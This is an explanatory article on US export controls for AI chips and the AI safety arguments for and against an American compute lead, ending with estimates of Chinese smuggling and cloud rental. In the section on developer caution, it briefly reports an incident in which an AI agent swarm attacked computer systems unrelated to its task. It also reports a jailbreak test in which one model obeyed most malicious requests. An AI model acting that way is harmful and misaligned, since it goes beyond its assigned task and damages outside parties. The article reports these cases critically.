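# The AI safety case for chip export controls, and its critics

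## What are AI chip export controls, and why did AI safety researchers take them up?

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules that require companies to get a government licence before they send the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, citing mainly military reasons. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, have since come to support them. They regard chips as the one ingredient of AI that a government can count and withhold, and some also believe that an American lead in computing power leaves more room for caution. Others in the field fear that the controls contribute to an arms race between the United States and China.

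### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in steps to improve the model's outputs, and each step takes a huge number of multiplications and additions. AI chips, many of which descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers, do thousands of these calculations at once. Fast links between chips allow thousands of them to train one model together. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

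US officials have more than once used 10^26 operations as a regulatory threshold for training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that a training run achieves about 30 per cent of it. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them would need about six and a half months and would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

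Demand for compute has also grown much faster than chips have improved. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months, while the compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which is why frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) comes from a small number of very rich companies. Running finished models takes chips as well. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that 90 per cent of its workload is running models rather than training them.

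### How a licence requirement works

A seller begins with the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes controlled goods by their technical characteristics. If the product is on the list, the seller checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Some combinations need no licence or qualify for a standing exception. For the rest, the seller applies to BIS, which announces in advance how it will judge applications. Some face a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and others are reviewed case by case. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra restrictions.

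The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, so most of them never pass through an American port. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rules. A chip made abroad falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Makers of advanced chips depend on American tools and design software, so US jurisdiction extends to foreign-owned factories.

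### The rules from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, BIS placed advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list for China. It also restricted the equipment Chinese factories would need to make such chips and limited the help American citizens and companies could give those factories. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants making logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better faced a presumption of denial. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the controls by pointing to China's use of such technology for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses. It did not cite the safety of AI systems themselves as a reason.

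At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links. In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange test. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it had either high calculating speed or high "performance density", roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. The density test makes it harder to get round the limit by combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so that they could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore,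 for example. It exempted chips for consumer applications. It did not decide whether to restrict remote access, meaning the rental of chips in a foreign data centre through the cloud, but asked for public comments.

The third set of rules was far wider. Until then, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts it, the controls had amounted to a line drawn around China and a few other countries. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

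- Eighteen close allies and partners could import chips almost freely, provided that the buyers certified they would not pass them on.
- Most of the world faced national caps. Companies could obtain larger allowances by meeting security standards, and small orders escaped the caps: BIS (2025) let a single buyer import, each year, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s.
- China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo remained shut out.

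The Diffusion Rule also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes as the first export control on model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had already published the weights. To close a loophole, BIS also required buyers in the allied countries to get permission before using their chips to train such models for companies from outside the group.

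None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have placed new burdens on American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The controls on China stayed, and BIS revised them again in 2026. The idea of controlling models as well as chips returned in June 2026, when, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount, BIS directed the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models.

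### Who brought the safety argument

The export controls concern chips for training AI in data centres, Lennart Heim said in a podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He remarked that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one "in your washing machine". Heim has done more than most to connect AI chips with AI safety. He led the work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*, and GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists him as an adjunct fellow. He then worked from January 2024 to December 2025 at RAND, an American policy research institute with long ties to the US military, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*.

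Tim Hwang wrote about the significance of computing hardware for AI governance as early as 2018. The fullest statement of the idea came in February 2024 from Sastry, Heim and seventeen co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, GovAI and Cambridge and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. One of the co-authors, Janet Egan, had proposed with Heim in 2023 that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, and President Biden adopted a version of the proposal in an executive order later that year. Egan then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When the Diffusion Rule appeared, she and Heim explained it on a podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a RAND paper on the rule, asked whether export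 controls could create a global AI ecosystem under American leadership. So the same small group worked on both the theory of governing AI through hardware and the details of actual chip rules.

### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues start from a problem with regulating AI at the point of use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but one copy of the finished model runs on a few dozen or fewer. Copies spread easily, thieves can steal the weights, and some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, would spread beyond the place where the model was running. They conclude that rules on deployment cannot be enough for the gravest risks, and that governments must also be able to govern development. That means monitoring its inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute, besides skilled people.

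Compute, they argue, has four properties that make it governable. It is detectable, because a large cluster of AI chips fills an industrial building and uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if need be by pulling the plug. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors, TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in turn relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The paper compares compute with the other inputs:

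| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, but examples support them. Once someone has posted a dataset online, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Two developers can also train on the same data at once, but they cannot both use the full capacity of the same chip. An algorithm that fits in a short paper is hard to keep within a country's borders. The standard example is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

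The case for controlling compute also has weaknesses. A government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. Chip supply is concentrated now, but China is spending heavily to change that.

### Where export controls fit

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government can use compute to govern AI. The first is visibility, which means learning who has large amounts of compute and for what purpose, for instance through reports from cloud companies or an international registry of chips. The second is allocation, which means steering compute towards some developers and away from others. The third is enforcement. A regulator might cut off a company that breaks safety rules, or require chips that cannot be connected into very large clusters. Sastry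 and colleagues call the more technical of these enforcement schemes highly speculative.

Export controls belong mainly under allocation, as a form of what the paper calls "negative redistribution", which means making it harder for particular countries to acquire compute. The paper cites the American controls as proof that governments already govern compute, but explicitly does not claim that those controls are wise or effective.

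BIS decides on a licence before the chip ships, based on the buyer and the declared use. The licence does not let BIS monitor what the chip computes afterwards, and the chip controls set no safety rules for permitted buyers. The controls can therefore affect AI safety only by changing who holds the compute. An American company can train a reckless model on the best chips without violating the controls, while a Chinese laboratory that wants the same chips for cancer research may get none. Heim and his co-authors call this bluntness a drawback and say it arises because governments cannot yet reliably monitor how chips are used.

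### Risks and guardrails

The same paper also lists many ways governing compute could go wrong. Monitoring could expose private information or trade secrets, and a regulator that collected details of every large training run would become a prime target for spies. Restrictions could slow economic growth. Central control over compute could entrench powerful companies or governments, including oppressive ones. Some dangerous models might fall below any compute threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Buyers who lose access will also look for ways around the restrictions, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, or building a supply chain without American parts. If they built such a supply chain, the United States would lose this means of control entirely.

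Only some of these dangers apply to export controls. The controls involve little surveillance of what people compute, so the privacy worries barely apply. But evasion and the growth of a separate Chinese supply chain are direct risks.

The paper proposes guardrails under which governments would leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use techniques that protect privacy, and reserve controls on compute for harms too large to put right afterwards. It also proposes legal safeguards against abuse and reviews at least once a year. The 2022 and 2023 rules do fairly well on scope, since the paper estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. It is harder to say whether the rules are reserved for harms that large, because a control on a whole country stops harmless work as well as dangerous work.

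### What better algorithms do to the controls

Progress in software is the most important limit for the safety argument. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and chips keep getting cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less effective each year, and a country short of chips can later reach today's capabilities with the chips it has.

If a capability needs ten times the compute a developer has, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year, the developer can reach it in about 3.3 years without buying more chips. In general, the delay is log(r)/log(g) years, where r is the ratio of the compute needed to the compute available, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency triples each year instead of doubling, a tenfold shortfall causes a delay of 2.1 years, and a threefold shortfall causes a delay of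 one year. Any additional chips, whether smuggled or made domestically, shorten the delay further.

However, the developer with more chips also gains from the same algorithms. Sastry and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown, argue that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best-supplied companies will use each improvement to build something more capable. In the example, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute after 3.3 years, and by then has built more capable models. This result also assumes that the follower does not have better algorithms than the leader. A shortage of chips gives the follower a reason to look for better algorithms, though Sastry and colleagues point out that every developer already has strong reasons to do so.

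The controls can therefore affect two kinds of danger differently. If the greatest risks come from whichever model is most capable at the time, a gap in compute can keep rivals from catching up with its developer for as long as the gap lasts. If the risks come from a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to design a pathogen, the controls only delay its spread to many others. Sastry and colleagues suggest using that delay for defence, by directing the large, governable stocks of compute to cybersecurity and biosecurity before smaller and cheaper machines can produce the threats.

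## Why would an American lead in computing power make AI safer?

Supporters of the controls give three reasons to expect AI to be safer if American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. A lead could give the Americans time to be careful. Scarce chips could limit how many people can build dangerous systems. And a country with more chips can run more AI, including AI that finds security holes or studies safety. These reasons rest on different premises, and they do not all require the same kind of lead.

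### Time to be careful

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the argument about time, although he first defended the controls on military grounds and did not mention slowing down. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and people asked whether the controls had failed. Amodei answered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have the technology for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

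He made the safety argument soon afterwards in an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. If the two countries are "neck and neck at every stage", he said, both will keep advancing the technology because it is worth so much to their economies and armies. Opponents of an American safety law can then object that China will jump ahead, and Amodei thought they had a point. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time for caution, so Amodei prefers to rely on export controls as far as possible. He called this his best guess and admitted that it "may be futile".

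The argument works only if a chip shortage leaves Chinese models further behind and the extra months are useful to safety researchers. American developers must also be at least as careful as their Chinese competitors, and must slow down when their lead allows it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why extra time could help, using a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer stays safe as long as its systems are no more capable than it knows how to handle. If capabilities rise more slowly, researchers have longer to study the systems at each level before the next one arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that the value of a delay depends on its timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn more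 from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

The evidence that American developers are more careful is mixed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Those figures concern misuse. The loss-of-control incident that most alarmed Amodei in 2026 happened at an American company, OpenAI, whose swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including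 at Anthropic.

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. In May, Anthropic put the American lead in models at "at least several months", well short of the year or two Amodei wants. It estimated that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's two policies therefore depend on each other, because the controls are meant to supply the time that pacing would use. In the essay, he accordingly asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

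### A model of the race

The idea that a lead lets a developer take more precautions predates the export controls. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled it as a mathematical game in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

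A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes precautions s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions below s − D. The rival's AI would then be safe with a probability of at most s − D, so that is the most it can expect from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the chance that the leader's AI is safe and 1 − e is what that outcome is worth to the rival. The rival therefore undercuts the leader only if s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. The leader can take precautions of D/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason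 to undercut it.

With e = 0.4 and D = 0.2, the leader can maintain s = 0.5 without being overtaken. To overtake, the rival would have to drop to 0.3, and staying behind is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the lead grows to 0.3, the leader can maintain s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls from a half to a quarter. With no lead, s is zero for any enmity above zero, which is the extreme case of Amodei's neck-and-neck race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a different model. There, a catastrophe hits both players whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect when they deploy, and the fear of coming second keeps them racing.

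Enmity matters as much as the lead. If a policy raised the lead (D) from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity (e) from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level would again be only 0.5, so any hostility that export controls cause reduces their safety benefit. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

The model's weakness for this purpose is that it gives speed no value in itself. Nobody in it earns more by launching six months earlier, so a leader who is sure of winning takes every precaution it can without losing, because taking fewer would only make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues show how much caution a lead allows, but they assume that the leader will choose it.

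### Fewer people with the means

The second argument concerns how many people could cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many developers can each act alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. For example, if each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of releasing something catastrophic, the total risk would be about 10 per cent with five developers and about 33 per cent with twenty.

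Armstrong and colleagues found a similar effect. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the level of precaution is inversely proportional to the number of teams, up to a maximum. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams sometimes reduces the danger.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids, that attackers have the advantage in both fields, and that compute, which governments can track, largely determines what an AI system can do. Sellers would therefore need a licence recording each chip and its recipient, inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and chips would report their own location. A chip can estimate its location to within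 tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect both the United States and China to have advanced AI, and they oppose an American attempt to monopolise it because they think China would sabotage the project rather than accept permanent inferiority. They do want to stop chips being smuggled into China, for example by a firm in Singapore that illegally sends licensed chips there. But comparing chips to uranium supports tracking every chip much more than it supports a large American lead over China.

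Rogue actors can get capable models from China because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Slowing those developers could delay when a terrorist can download a truly dangerous model. This route may be becoming less important, since Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

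The controls can reduce the number of frontier developers only to a limited extent. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build frontier or near-frontier models, and one in China. If the Chinese company dropped out, most of the competitors would remain. For Amodei, the important difference is that a single American law could then bind them all.

### More AI at work

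The third argument holds even if Chinese models are as good as American ones. Heim made it in the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), where he expected China to match American models that year. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but cannot make it in bulk or try out many others. Similarly, a country with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model and still have too few to run it widely.

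Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees". He wrote that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could put about ten times as many of them to work. However, a chart in his commentary shows the United States with 77 per cent of compute and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of just over six. He saw the capacity to run more AI systems as the real American advantage, and was thinking mainly of economic strength and technological leadership.

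The extra AI workers would improve safety only if they did protective work and if having more of them made protection more effective. Cybersecurity is perhaps the best case, since more AI systems can search more software for flaws. Biology is harder because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, many viruses still have no cure and a new pathogen would spread faster than people could develop defences against it. If an attacker has to succeed only once, even nine defenders for every attacker may not be enough.

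Heim's argument is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's. If China can match any single American model, the United States has no lead in capability that would let it proceed more cautiously, however many chips it owns. Anthropic calls the intelligence of the models the most important front in the competition.

Parrack (2026), who works at the research organisation Forethought, tries to combine the two in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety, and thinks the United States could do it without giving up its main advantage, which is a ninefold national lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

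The first of the estimate's two parts compares single companies. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The two figures are consistent with speed growing as the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87. Under that rule, if the Chinese laboratory has one unit of compute and the American laboratory has 3.5, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with one unit. With two units, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could put the remaining 1.5 into safety and security.

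The second part compares the two countries. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and China puts half of its unit into research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 units left to run AI for other purposes, 17 times China's remaining 0.5.

That figure depends on treating American research as one programme. If four American companies each matched China's half unit, they would use two units and leave seven, and the ratio would fall to 14. Parrack also discusses the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States cannot, and the danger that the export controls fail while American developers are going slowly. The calculation also depends on both sides using their chips equally well and having models of similar quality, and on twice the compute producing twice the useful work. Bauschard's criticism of Amodei applies here too,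 because military power also requires factories, minerals, energy and trained people, which AI workers do not automatically provide.

A compute lead can also be expressed as time. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a ninefold shortage would cause a delay of about 1.6 years (log(9)/log(4)), and a 3.5-fold shortage a delay of about eleven months. Anthropic reported a lead of several months, which is shorter than either delay, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways, including distillation.

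### Would the leader slow down?

The weakest step in the argument about time is the assumption that American companies will use their lead for safety. The chip controls don't require them to, and the companies also race one another. For OpenAI, the D in the formula is partly its lead over Anthropic or Google, and a ban on sales to China does not increase that lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's own company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and calls a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes.

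A lead can even give a developer more reason to move fast. If AI helps to build better AI, as Amodei argued in 2025, a developer that keeps going may turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Anthropic's paper in May called 2026 a possible "breakaway opportunity for American AI", which suggests that the company did not plan to slow down. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he hopes that a leader's good practices will spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence.

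The existing ninefold US lead in compute has not persuaded politicians that there is time to spare, and it is hard to know how large a lead would. In September 2026, nearly four years after the first controls, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

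The best answer to all this is that governments can require pacing. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that a law would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, so none of them would lose ground to the others by complying. The controls would then hold off China while the law restrained the companies at home. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws and chip controls "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous systems.

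In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

He again paired this with "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei describes the proposal as an "early outline", and an American law could safely slow American companies only while the lead lasted. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need laboratories "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

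Without such a law, the companies have taken some voluntary steps. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the evaluators had started work by November. They make it easier to check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not in themselves slow development. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was considering slower development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Parrack reports that OpenAI also had to pause work and cancelled a release, and that these setbacks, together with failed training runs, delayed it by weeks to months.

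OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop, even in a race. But they followed failures in its own systems, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up several months of a comfortable lead as a precaution. Parrack draws the more hopeful lesson that if rushing causes accidents that set companies back by months, a steadier pace may lose little time overall, and companies would have a selfish reason to adopt it.

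### What theft would do to a lead

All of this assumes the leader can keep what it has built. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models. Parrack writes that frontier developers are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need government help to do so.

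Theft weakens the argument about time more than the others. In the race model, it pushes D towards zero, which reduces the precautions the leader can take without falling behind. Caution can also increase the risk of theft, because a company that spends six months testing a finished model gives thieves six more months to steal the weights. Parrack would use some of the time gained by pacing to improve security, but this helps only if the improvements come before the theft.

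Stolen weights also make it harder to stop terrorists by controlling chips, since a few dozen chips may be enough to run a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights as a separate task from tracking chips. Of the advantages that a lead in computing power gives America, greater capacity would best survive a theft. China could copy the best American model in a day, but with a ninth of the compute it could run only about a ninth as many copies, and it would have far fewer chips to train the next model.

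## Have the controls kept computing power out of China?

The controls have only partly kept computing power out of China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese developers could use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips. It expected this to rise to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent coming from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The United States still had about 16 times as much compute for training AI.

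These estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. This makes very different chips comparable, but doesn't account for their memory or the links between them.

### Legal imports and the January rule

For years most of China's AI chips arrived legally. In 2024 Chinese buyers received roughly a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s or H20s, both weakened models for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring licences for them in April 2025, but together those chips had only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

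In January 2026 BIS eased its limits on selling China a much better chip, the H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. Sellers must show that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

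McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the cap would allow about a million H200s. Those would raise the AI compute installed in China in 2026 to 3.5 times what it would be if China relied on its own chips. CNAS (2026) estimated the cap at almost 900,000 chips, still more than twice the expected Chinese output. McGuire also doubted that BIS could enforce the conditions, since it has few ways to prove that a seller's certification is false.

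Nvidia's H200 chips did not enter China in large numbers, and by January the Chinese government was doing as much as the US government to keep them out. Chinese customs officials told agents that month that H200s were not permitted to enter, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Nvidia received licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term.

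### Chinese chips, made at home and abroad

China's chip production is growing from a small base. According to ServerNews, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure using assumptions that favoured Huawei. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. The shortage is also visible at individual sites. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute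 gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

A Chinese designer can also have chips made in a foreign factory through an intermediary that hides the real customer. It is hard to estimate separately how many chips are made this way, because the finished product may look like any other Chinese chip. BIS tells factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways designers with ties to China could overcome that presumption.

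### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country, and the upper estimate would be more than half.

Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold, so Epoch estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways, once from diversion and once from sales. For the diversion estimate, it started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowered that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, most likely around a quarter.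 Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year in 2024, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

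Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, but the case shows how little an export check reveals about where chips end up. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026.

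Epoch's range may be too narrow, because averaging the two estimates reduced the spread even though both rely partly on the same news reports. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate was lower, at 452,000, but its range of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps with most of Epoch's. Customs records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls consistent with smuggling. Small purchases also continue. Using Chinese government records, the research group C4ADS (2026) found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million.

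### Renting chips abroad, and the November rule

These smuggling figures exclude remote access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could be renting after American laboratories have taken their share, and the lower one is more likely, according to the post. Analysts at ChinaTalk estimated about a million, as did the Institute for Progress for 2026. The institute forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that was before BIS changed the rules.

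Until then, renting was mostly lawful, because the controls covered the movement of goods, and a customer abroad only sent in computing jobs. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* reports that many Chinese companies trained their models in foreign data centres and ran the finished models at home. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round the controls.

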